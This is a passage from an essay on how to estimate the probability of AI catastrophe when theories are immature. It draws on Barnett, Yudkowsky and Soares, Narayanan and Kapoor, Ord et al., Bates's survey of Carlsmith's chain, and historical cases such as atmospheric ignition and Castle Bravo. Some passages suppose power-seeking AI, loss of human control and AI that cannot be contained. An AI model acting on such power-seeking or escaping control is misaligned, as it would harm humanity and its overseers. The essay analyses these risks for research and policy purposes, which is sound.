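The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if disaster is coming than if it isn't. A credence of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so reaching 50% takes evidence with a ratio of 19. Barnett gives the example of someone whose estimate rises from 5% to 95% after seeing deep learning develop, which takes a ratio of 19 × 19 = 361. Someone who starts at 50% needs a ratio of only 19 to become 95% sure of disaster, and equally strong evidence in the other direction to become 95% sure of safety.

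Barnett is therefore right that ignorance alone cannot justify 95% confidence in disaster, but this does not mean that only the worried side must supply evidence. Barnett and the opponent disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggests, since the opponent did not think such general arguments could justify a credence above 50% either.

The age of the fear is weak evidence against it. One commenter pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, and that this was no reason to doubt the Wright brothers, who had technical grounds for their belief. Reassurance is just as old. Eliot's optimist, Trost, insists that "When we cease, they cease," because machines need people to build and run them.

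Technical evidence can also raise the estimated probability of disaster without changing anyone's reasons for thinking AI dangerous. The probability of disaster by a given date is roughly the probability that superintelligence arrives by then, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it does. Suppose someone puts the second probability at 50% because of abstract arguments. If rapid progress raises the first from 10% to 60%, the total rises from 5% to 30%. Barnett objects that someone who always expected superintelligence eventually should not worry more because it is coming soon, unless the faster route is also riskier. That is correct for an estimate with no end date, but not for an estimate of disaster by 2050 or 2100.

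Other commenters doubted that technical detail was the right thing to ask for. One wrote that, to judge a flood warning, knowing which direction the water is coming from and the shape of the land matters more than knowing hydrodynamics. This is reasonable, but broad arguments are harder to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that their critics have no standard argument or single text to respond to.

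In a separate discussion, Barnett estimated a roughly 1% chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century, partly because complex life has survived for hundreds of millions of years. Intelligent life would still exist if AI replaced humanity, so this estimate is compatible with a much higher probability of disaster for people.

### Can people build what they don't understand?

So far, ignorance has affected only what people should believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that it usually affects the danger itself, by keeping it away. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were in no position to build a nuclear bomb. They think AI is different, for these reasons:

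1. In most fields, people can't make a very powerful device without understanding it, so disagreement among experts shows that the device is a long way off.
2. Developers grow AI instead of designing its workings. They choose a network and its data, and a training process adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well. Nobody picks those numbers or can fully explain what they do.
3. So AI can become powerful while experts still disagree about how it works.
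4. Therefore the field's immaturity gives no reassurance, and should worry us.

They ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow bombs, making larger explosions every year while still arguing about what caused them.

The history of technology contradicts the first premise. Chinese alchemists made gunpowder roughly nine centuries before chemists could explain combustion. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a hundred years before the science of thermodynamics existed. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and scientists still debate exactly how general anaesthetics work. The nuclear bomb looks more like the exception. Nobody could have developed it by trial and error with gradually larger bombs, because there is no nuclear explosion below a certain mass of fuel.

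These cases make immaturity a weaker sign of safety than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, but they support the next part of the argument by showing that people can make powerful things before they can explain them. They also make AI less unusual, which is mildly reassuring because humanity survived gunpowder and steam. When a boiler burst, it killed the people nearby, and engineers could study the wreckage. Doctors learned safe doses of aspirin from patients long before they knew its mechanism. People stayed fairly safe by learning from a record of failures rather than by understanding how the thing worked, and they could build that record because most failures were small. People can learn this way from today's AI, but not from a superintelligence that caused an irreversible disaster.

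Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the disagreement over AI with the Manhattan Project, where in their view nearly every scientist would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. The comparison is uneven because those scientists would have been agreeing about what such a war would do, and they could still have disagreed about whether it was likely. AI researchers disagree both about what superintelligence would do and about whether anyone will build it soon.

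If people can build a technology without understanding it well, their ignorance can make it harder to control. One commenter on AI forecasting is more pessimistic because they find it hard to predict when and how human-level AI will arrive. It seems difficult to make a system safe without being able to predict basic facts about it, such as when it will understand its own situation. Some precautions, such as keeping a system off the internet, require less foresight, but they can also fail if the system has unexpected abilities.

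Yudkowsky and Soares's argument removes one reason for comfort but does not show that disaster is probable. They acknowledge that disagreement among experts does not establish their book's thesis either, and they tell readers to judge the arguments themselves.

### Should policy rest on unreliable probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and that governments should not use them to justify restrictive policies. A forecaster can base a probability on the record of similar events, on a well-tested theory, or on personal judgement. Only judgement is available for extinction from AI. We trust a forecaster's judgement when it has often been right, but nobody has a track record of predicting a kind of event that has never happened. Narayanan had already questioned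 the focus on extinction in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which argues that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it.

The premise about track records is strong. A commenter in another discussion noted that if superintelligence fails to arrive in the next ten years, people who gave it a 2%, 20% or 60% chance could all still think they were right. This slightly overstates the problem, because an uneventful decade is about two and a half times as probable under a 2% forecast as under a 60% one (0.98 against 0.40). But it would barely help distinguish a 2% forecast from a 0.002% one. The problem is worse for extinction, since nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

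However, if nobody can defend an estimate of 20%, nobody can defend one of 0.01% either, and a government that ignores the danger is acting as though the probability were close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid relying on a low estimate by recommending policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, but people who cite their argument as proof that the danger is negligible are treating a low estimate as reliable.

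The philosopher Richard Chappell has set out an argument that needs only a rough lower bound. He wrote *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* for philosophers who dismiss AI risk, and it answers Narayanan and Kapoor only indirectly:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and a reasonable person gives at least a 1% chance to its arriving within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
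3. Even if progress is gradual, it is highly credible that people would slowly lose control of their own affairs.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count as one.
5. Therefore AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

Anyone who rejects a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years has to be more than 99% sure that it is further away. One commenter was that sure, arguing that out of all possible decades, any given one has far less than a 1% chance of being the one in which superintelligence arrives. The commenter also argued that superintelligence would need to notice which skills it lacks and learn them, which language models can't do, and that early excitement had misled people before. Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea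 discussed machine intelligence in the 1840s, a century before the first general-purpose digital computer.

Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen startling progress, and in which a fair number of experts think it may be near. He thought it incredible to deny that the present would be on a list of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computing before superintelligence. Another participant started from a 25% chance over the next century. Spread evenly, that gives 2.5% per decade, and dividing by five to be cautious still leaves 0.5%, which this participant thought was worth worrying about. Now that AI is solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, it is hard to be 99% sure that present methods lead nowhere near superintelligence.

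The fourth premise is weaker, because "can't be confident" has no fixed meaning. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving and humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving it, the risk of extinction is 0.1%. If the chance of survival is 99.9% instead, the risk is a hundred times smaller. Some readers would say we can't be confident of survival in either case. Many other technologies might meet that standard too, and society could not treat them all as urgent.

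The argument still works for modest measures. Research into a danger costs little compared with a disaster, so a rough lower bound on the risk may be enough to justify it, provided the research can achieve something. The sceptical commenter argued that it can't, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist, and Chappell declined to judge the point. Since then, researchers have been able to study reward-seeking in experiments, at least in weaker systems. The case for banning or severely restricting AI depends much more on how large the risk is, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest. Chappell leaves open what form precautions should take, so his argument and their objection could both be right.

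### What does a stated probability include?

People's probability estimates differ partly because they are reporting different things. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes two conventions in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Under "inside view norms", people report what their own model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first adjust for flaws or gaps in the model that they can't identify. Someone who can't imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate would put the probability of cooperation near zero under the first convention, but perhaps at 10% or 30% under the second.

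Ngo gives several reasons for adjusting. One is that a question may be unclear in ways nobody has noticed yet. Someone who asked a hundred years ago whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years would not have considered whether digital people count as humans. Another is that the true answer may be something nobody can conceive of. Two hundred years ago, someone listing candidates for the fastest-moving science of 2023 would not have thought of computer science.

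People who follow different conventions for stating probabilities easily misunderstand each other. One person might give a 90% probability of catastrophe, meaning that their model contains very few ways to survive. The other hears a claim to forecast the future with remarkable accuracy, and they end up arguing about forecasting instead of AI. Ngo found this happening in his debate with Yudkowsky. He advises people to describe their models directly ("I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive") and to state whether a number allows for unknown flaws. Allowing for unknown flaws would be necessary even if everyone agreed, unlike the adjustment Geoffrey Hinton makes when he lowers his estimate because his colleagues worry less.

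Ngo estimates the size of this uncertainty from the kind of evidence behind a model, including how long its owner has thought about the subject and how many successful predictions it has produced. He suggests that a full report would give one percentage for true, one for false and one for uncertainty that the model cannot resolve. If a report on catastrophe gives 60% yes, 10% no and 30% unresolved, the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how much of the unresolved 30% is counted as catastrophe. Ngo admits that people, himself included, usually count it against whichever claim they think has the burden of proof, and that this is unprincipled. As one commenter put it, doubting your model lets you avoid a pessimistic conclusion only if your *prior*, the credence you held before using the model, is reassuring.

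A simple model of "high variance" shows the effect of growing uncertainty. Suppose we could score how well the future goes on a single scale, with catastrophe below a certain line, and that each person's beliefs about the score form a bell curve. An optimist's curve is centred two units above the line, and a pessimist's two units below. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures the curve's width.

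| Spread of beliefs | Optimist's catastrophe probability | Pessimist's catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2% | 98% |
| 2 units | 16% | 84% |
| 4 units | 31% | 69% |

As the spread grows, the optimist becomes more worried and the pessimist less so. Poor understanding is therefore a reason not to be nearly certain of either disaster or safety. But the estimates move towards 50% because the curve is symmetrical, not because of ignorance as such. Someone whose prior is 1%, based on the record of past inventions, should greatly lower a doubtful estimate of 90% and raise a doubtful estimate of 0.001%. Someone equally ignorant who thinks of AI as a more intelligent successor species has a much higher prior, and may hardly lower the 90% at all.

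## How far should a risk estimate move when its theory may be wrong?

People who doubt a theory should move its estimate towards what they would believe without it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the arithmetic. An expert's calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

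P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The expert gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. A reader also needs P(not A), the probability that the argument is seriously flawed, and P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if it is.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Multiplying these two figures and adding the small risk that remains if the report is right gives an overall probability just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the report was flawed than that it was right and a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

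The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose a theory puts the probability of catastrophe at 95%, but there is a 50% chance that the theory is flawed, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 5%. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5, or 50%.

Rearranging the formula shows how far an estimate should move:

Change = P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)]

The chance of a flaw determines how far the estimate moves toward the fallback. In the 95% example, it covers half of a 90-point gap. In the safety report example, it covers only a thousandth of the gap, but this still multiplies the estimate by a thousand because the starting figure was so small. This is why Ord and colleagues concentrate on tiny probabilities of enormous harm, since an extra one in a million chance deserves attention when the harm is a billion deaths but not when it is a house fire.

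GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes the common rule of thumb that people who lack confidence in a model should avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. This is often right. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, when the chance of a mistake in the model is greater than one in a billion. But the rule fails when the probability one would assign without the model is even closer to 0 or 1 than the model's estimate. If a bad argument gave a 1% chance that dropping a pencil would destroy the world, finding the flaw should lower the estimate to almost zero.

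### Where can an argument go wrong?

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model (which bodies to include, and their positions, speeds and masses), and then does the sums. The theory and model need not be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. Writing T for an adequate theory, M for an adequate model and C for correct calculations:

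P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Past calculations have failed in all three ways, and there is some evidence about how often. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, because many never lead to a retraction.

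For AI, nearly all the doubt is about whether theorists understand how AI systems acquire aims, and whether the six steps in Carlsmith's estimate describe the danger properly. Hardly any concerns the arithmetic, because anyone can check the multiplication. Someone who gave the theory and the six-step description each a 70% chance of being adequate would give the whole argument about a 49% chance, close to the even chance in the example above.

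### The collider safety reports

Particle physics provides the best-documented test of the method. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether its collisions might destroy the Earth, for example by creating strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, and the Moon and stars have survived. An influential analysis using this argument put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year.

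Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that analysis. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The wider safety case did have a flaw. Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They argued instead from when the Earth formed. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours, so the Earth's late formation suggests that such disasters strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. They reasoned that because nature produces the dangerous kinds of collision at least a thousand times more often than accelerators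 do, the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year.

The physicist Adrian Kent then found what *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* calls a "fundamental error" in the replacement. A lump of strange matter cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a planet's formation date is not evidence of how often such lumps destroy planets. Tegmark and Bostrom's extended paper thanks Kent for spotting loopholes and uses formation dates only for *vacuum decay*, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state, which could sterilise a region before it had any planets. Kent also objected to the factor of a thousand, because more cautious assumptions reduced it to ten. Nobody had shown that those assumptions were improbable enough to support a bound of one in a trillion.

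This showed that a figure like one in a trillion can depend on an argument with a much larger chance of being wrong, not that colliders were dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument has even a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, almost all the remaining risk lies in the case where it fails, so it hardly matters whether the calculated figure is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻¹².

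Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings is more useful because it gives several arguments. Black holes made at the LHC should evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, a stable black hole could be dangerous when made at the LHC but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which physicists also think is unlikely. If it did lose its charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or be of a kind that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in 10,000. The gain is smaller when the arguments share assumptions.

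AI developers face a similar problem when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that confidence can fall towards zero when a safety case needs many independent claims to be true together. With twenty such claims, each 95% likely, the chance that all are true is only 36%. The paper suggests supporting a single claim with several different arguments. The remaining 64% is the chance that the safety case is unsound, not the chance of disaster, so the risk estimate depends mostly on how likely disaster would be if the case were unsound.

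### What should we believe if the theory is wrong?

The fallback is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that we have "very little idea" what value to use for the LHC. Possible sources are a person's prior, the record of similar cases, the estimates of informed people who reject the theory, and a separate argument that doesn't share the theory's assumptions.

All of these are disputed for AI, including which past cases count as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nothing justifies any particular estimate of extinction. Their objection applies to the fallback estimate at least as strongly as to the original theory. Assuming a low fallback estimate just because an argument for catastrophe is flawed would be another case of Alexander's safe uncertainty fallacy.

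How much this matters depends on how doubtful the theory is. The table shows the overall probability of catastrophe when the theory's own estimate is 95%.

| Chance that the theory is sound | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 5% | Fallback of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 86.0% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 54.5% |

People can disagree greatly about the fallback and still reach similar answers if the theory is probably sound, but the fallback largely determines the result if the theory has only a 10% chance of being sound. The critics are therefore right that the formula reintroduces ignorance, especially where the theory is least mature.

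The formula still sets limits, because the fallback must lie between 0 and 1. A person who gives the 95% theory a 50% chance of being sound cannot consistently put the probability of catastrophe below 47.5% or above 97.5%. Someone who puts it at 5% can give the theory at most about a 5% chance of being sound, and others can reasonably ask why.

A correction can also count the same doubt twice, if someone applies the formula to a probability that already follows Ngo's "Knightian norms".

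### What happens when every step is uncertain?

People may accept an argument's structure and still be unsure of the numbers that go into it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) studies this problem in estimates of alien life. Its simplest example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and multiplying the middle values, 0.1 each, gives a chance of one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance of an empty galaxy is negligible. But when the researchers repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21% of cases. The average was still 100 stars with intelligent life, because a few draws gave very large numbers.

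In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates applied the method to AI. Bates asked 42 people from online forums concerned with AI risk for the probability of each step in a chain adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that human-level AI is invented. A computer picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying an average answer for each step.

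A smaller example shows why the typical result is so low. Imagine that a disaster needs two steps, and that each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal credence. There are four equally likely combinations:

| Step one | Step two | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%. One low probability makes the product small however high the others are, because multiplying by a probability never increases a number. The mean is higher because every step is likely in a few of the combinations.

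### Should a decision use the mean or the typical result?

People who must decide now should use the mean probability. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the revised version of Bates's essay, describes a bet whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. Bates prefers the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 9% and would lead someone to refuse the bet.

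Another commenter showed that 1.6% can't be the survey's overall probability of catastrophe. In the revised results, the chance of being in a world where the risk exceeds 35% was 7.6%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. The mean of the simulated results was about 9.6%.

That mean can be found without the simulation, because when steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. In the two-step example, 50% × 50% is 25%. Bates checked this at a commenter's request and got 9.7%, with the small difference apparently due to missing answers. Uncertainty about the numbers had changed the typical result but not the probability to use when betting.

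The method is still appropriate for estimating whether aliens exist, because Sandberg and colleagues wanted the chance that the number of civilisations is close to zero, which they couldn't learn from an average of 100. In Bates's chain, however, each product is already the probability of the event that matters. The geometric mean of the odds is also legitimate for combining several experts' forecasts into one, and some of Bates's critics accepted it for that purpose.

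Bates's main reply was that the spread matters more than any average, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies. A house might have a 1% yearly risk of fire if one electrician wired it and a 50% risk if another did. Its owner should find out who did the work before buying expensive insurance. This spread is the between-model variance again, and it is a good reason to investigate only if it reflects something that people could discover. A 10% risk can be split on paper into an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or of 1% or 19%, and a survey of opinions doesn't show which split corresponds to a real difference between worlds.

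### Linked steps and missing routes

Bates's simulation treats the steps as independent. If one hidden fact made both steps in the small example likely or both unlikely, the only possible results would be 1% and 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. Similarly, AI that turns out to be much more capable than expected could be harder both to align and to contain.

The survey contains evidence of such links. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different people, the mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%. Some of this increase may reflect general optimism or pessimism rather than real links between the steps. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It is also sensitive to outliers, since removing them raised the 1.6% figure to about 7%.

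For systems with linked parts, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, favour Bayesian networks, which let the probability of one event depend on others. These networks need more judgements from their users, and where evidence is sparse the results depend heavily on the starting probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes simulation as ideal for combining many uncertain factors, but warns that its results are only as good as its inputs. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic, which used the same simple chain but reached answers more than ten million times apart.

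A chain also omits any route to disaster that skips one of its steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* acknowledges this and describes estimates based on its premises as lower bounds. Bates's version assumes that only one dangerous AI is ever built, so containing it ends the danger. If two independent routes to catastrophe each had a 10% probability, the total probability of catastrophe would be 19%.

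Having many steps can by itself produce a low answer. A respondent who knew nothing and answered 50% to all six questions would imply a probability of 1.6%, the same as Bates's headline figure. Carlsmith also warns of the opposite danger, that with very few steps it is easy to overlook how many things have to go wrong. The model-error formula can allow for missing routes. If the list of steps may be incomplete, the model may be inadequate, and the fallback estimate should be higher than the chain's own figure.

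### When does a correction change a decision?

Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, argues that analysts should design such estimates to support decisions. A correction matters to a decision only if it carries the probability across the threshold at which a different choice becomes better. For a precaution that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk of a disaster with cost D, the simplest threshold is:

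t = C / (r × D)

Let the disaster cost 1,000 units. A precaution that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above 1%. If it costs 60 units, the probability must be above 60%. We can then ask how high the fallback would have to be to reach the threshold:

Break-even fallback = [t − P(X|A) × P(A)] / P(not A)

With the 95% theory and an even chance of a flaw, the cheap precaution is justified whatever the fallback estimate is, because the theory alone contributes 47.5%. The expensive precaution requires a risk of 60%, so it breaks even when the fallback is (0.60 − 0.475) / 0.5, or 25%. People who put the fallback at 5% should lower their overall estimate from 95% to 50%, which means rejecting the expensive precaution but keeping the cheap one. People who put it at 50% should accept both.

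Ord and colleagues applied a test of this kind to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must be below about one in 6.5 million. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and asked for further analysis. The limit of 1,000 deaths was an illustration, and a different limit would change the answer in proportion.

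The choice between the mean and the typical result can matter in the same way. Bates wrote for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, which had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to greatly change its priorities. That figure falls between Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% and the simulated mean of 9.6%. Yet Bates thought that most work on reducing AI risk would remain worth its cost at either estimate.

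Applying a threshold also requires comparing an action with its alternatives. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues point out that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers often have to use rough and contested probabilities. It argues that higher stakes justify acting at lower probabilities.

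Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using such forecasts, but they think a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their objection is strongest when the break-even fallback falls within the range over which informed people disagree, as it does for the expensive precaution, and much weaker when every fallback in that range leads to the same choice.

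## How did earlier judgements made without a mature theory turn out?

One way to choose a fallback estimate is to look at how people fared when they judged new dangers without a tested theory. Five twentieth-century cases are unusually well documented. Two concern nuclear weapons, and the others concern power reactors, spaceflight and genetic engineering.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues who were planning the first atomic bomb that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release energy, which might set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicists knew a good deal about how nuclei collide, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

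Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. The fullest account of the reasoning is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that would escape as radiation:

Safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

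The reaction can keep going only if this ratio falls below 1. Where they had no data, the three authors deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy, and that each fusion releases the most energy any likely reaction could give. Even then, the ratio never fell below 1.6, according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a step-by-step reading of the report. It reached 1.6 only at billions of degrees, while a bomb reaches millions. The reaction would also have needed a ball of air about 57 metres in radius at that temperature, and heating one would have taken roughly a hundred million times the usable energy the first bomb released.

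"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" acknowledged that a fusion reaction might spread through the air in a more complicated way than those it covered. It also called for further work, because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

A safety factor of 1.6 compares two rates of energy flow and is not a probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report neither estimates the chance of catastrophe nor gives readers a way to derive it. But Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the risk had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. A three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive in 1945, about 2.3 billion people, amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths.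 When Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

The project went ahead with the test in July 1945, and the air did not ignite. Better evidence that the physicists were right came only after the test. In the 1950s researchers at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, and found it less likely than Teller's group had assumed. In 1979 physicists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory showed in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* that no explosion could set off a spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

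### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It had tested one large thermonuclear device before, Ivy Mike, which needed refrigerated fuel and filled a three-storey building. Bravo instead used a solid lithium compound, with about 40% lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. The designers expected neutrons to turn the lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that they thought the lithium-7 would do almost nothing.

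The designers predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their range as 4 to 8 megatons. However, *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), cites a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave a much higher upper limit, at the request of the scientists running the test. By this account, the designers thought 15 megatons was possible but did not expect it. The message was written before the test, so it is better evidence than later stories that the yield astonished everyone.

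The planners also had to predict where radioactive debris would fall. After Mike, researchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. The planners concluded that most of it had probably stayed in the stratosphere, where it would spread out and decay before coming down. They knew this was unproven and added three safety margins for Bravo. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of six, included smaller particles, and widened the predicted path from 10 to 15 degrees on each side. But they still assumed that debris from the stratosphere would fall too slowly to endanger anyone nearby.

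The test planners decided not to evacuate the neighbouring atolls, although they had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll before the Mike test. The apparent lack of fallout from Mike had made such precautions look excessive, and the armed services now had less money.

The Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. It also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

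The lithium mistake probably wasn't the main cause of the harm, although it is the best-known error. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if the yield had been as expected. A 7-megaton test later that spring, Castle Union, produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's. The more serious error was to leave out fallout from the stratosphere. The three safety margins all adjusted a model that did not include this mechanism, so they gave no protection against it.

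A safety margin against a danger people had identified worked much better. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had insisted on keeping aircraft far enough away to be safe from a yield of more than 15 megatons, which may have prevented immediate deaths.

Both weapons cases also involved a reaction that nobody had measured well. Teller's group assumed that nitrogen fused as easily as it possibly could, while Bravo's designers based their best estimate on lithium-7 contributing almost nothing. When unknown effects can only add to the danger, an estimate that sets them to zero is likely to be too low.

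### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1950s, McCullough, Mills and Teller noted in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences. Engineers therefore had no record from which to calculate how often such accidents would happen. By the early 1970s they had data on how often pumps, valves and pipes failed, but no large commercial water-cooled reactor had melted its core.

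The US government asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk. The Reactor Safety Study, which his team published in 1975, combined two kinds of diagram to estimate the probability of a rare accident from the failure rates of ordinary parts.

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and traces what could follow. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. The tree branches according to whether the emergency cooling works. If the cooling fails one time in 100, a broken pipe leads to core damage once in 100,000 years of operation. A real tree has many more branches, for other safety systems such as the containment building.

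An analyst builds a *fault tree* by working backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and uses it to calculate the probabilities for the event tree. If the cooling fails only when two pumps fail, and each fails independently one time in ten, both fail one time in 100. If a broken power supply could also stop the cooling by itself, the analyst adds the probability of that.

The estimate depends on which causes of failure are included. Suppose that in one case out of 20, a fire disables both pumps at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The cooling then fails about 6% of the time instead of 1%, and core damage becomes six times as likely. One such failure occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned through cables and disabled several safety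 systems together.

Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In its summary, the team compared accidents at 100 reactors with other dangers and found that the reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people or more. Supporters of nuclear power used these figures to argue that reactors were acceptably safe, and the government continued to license them.

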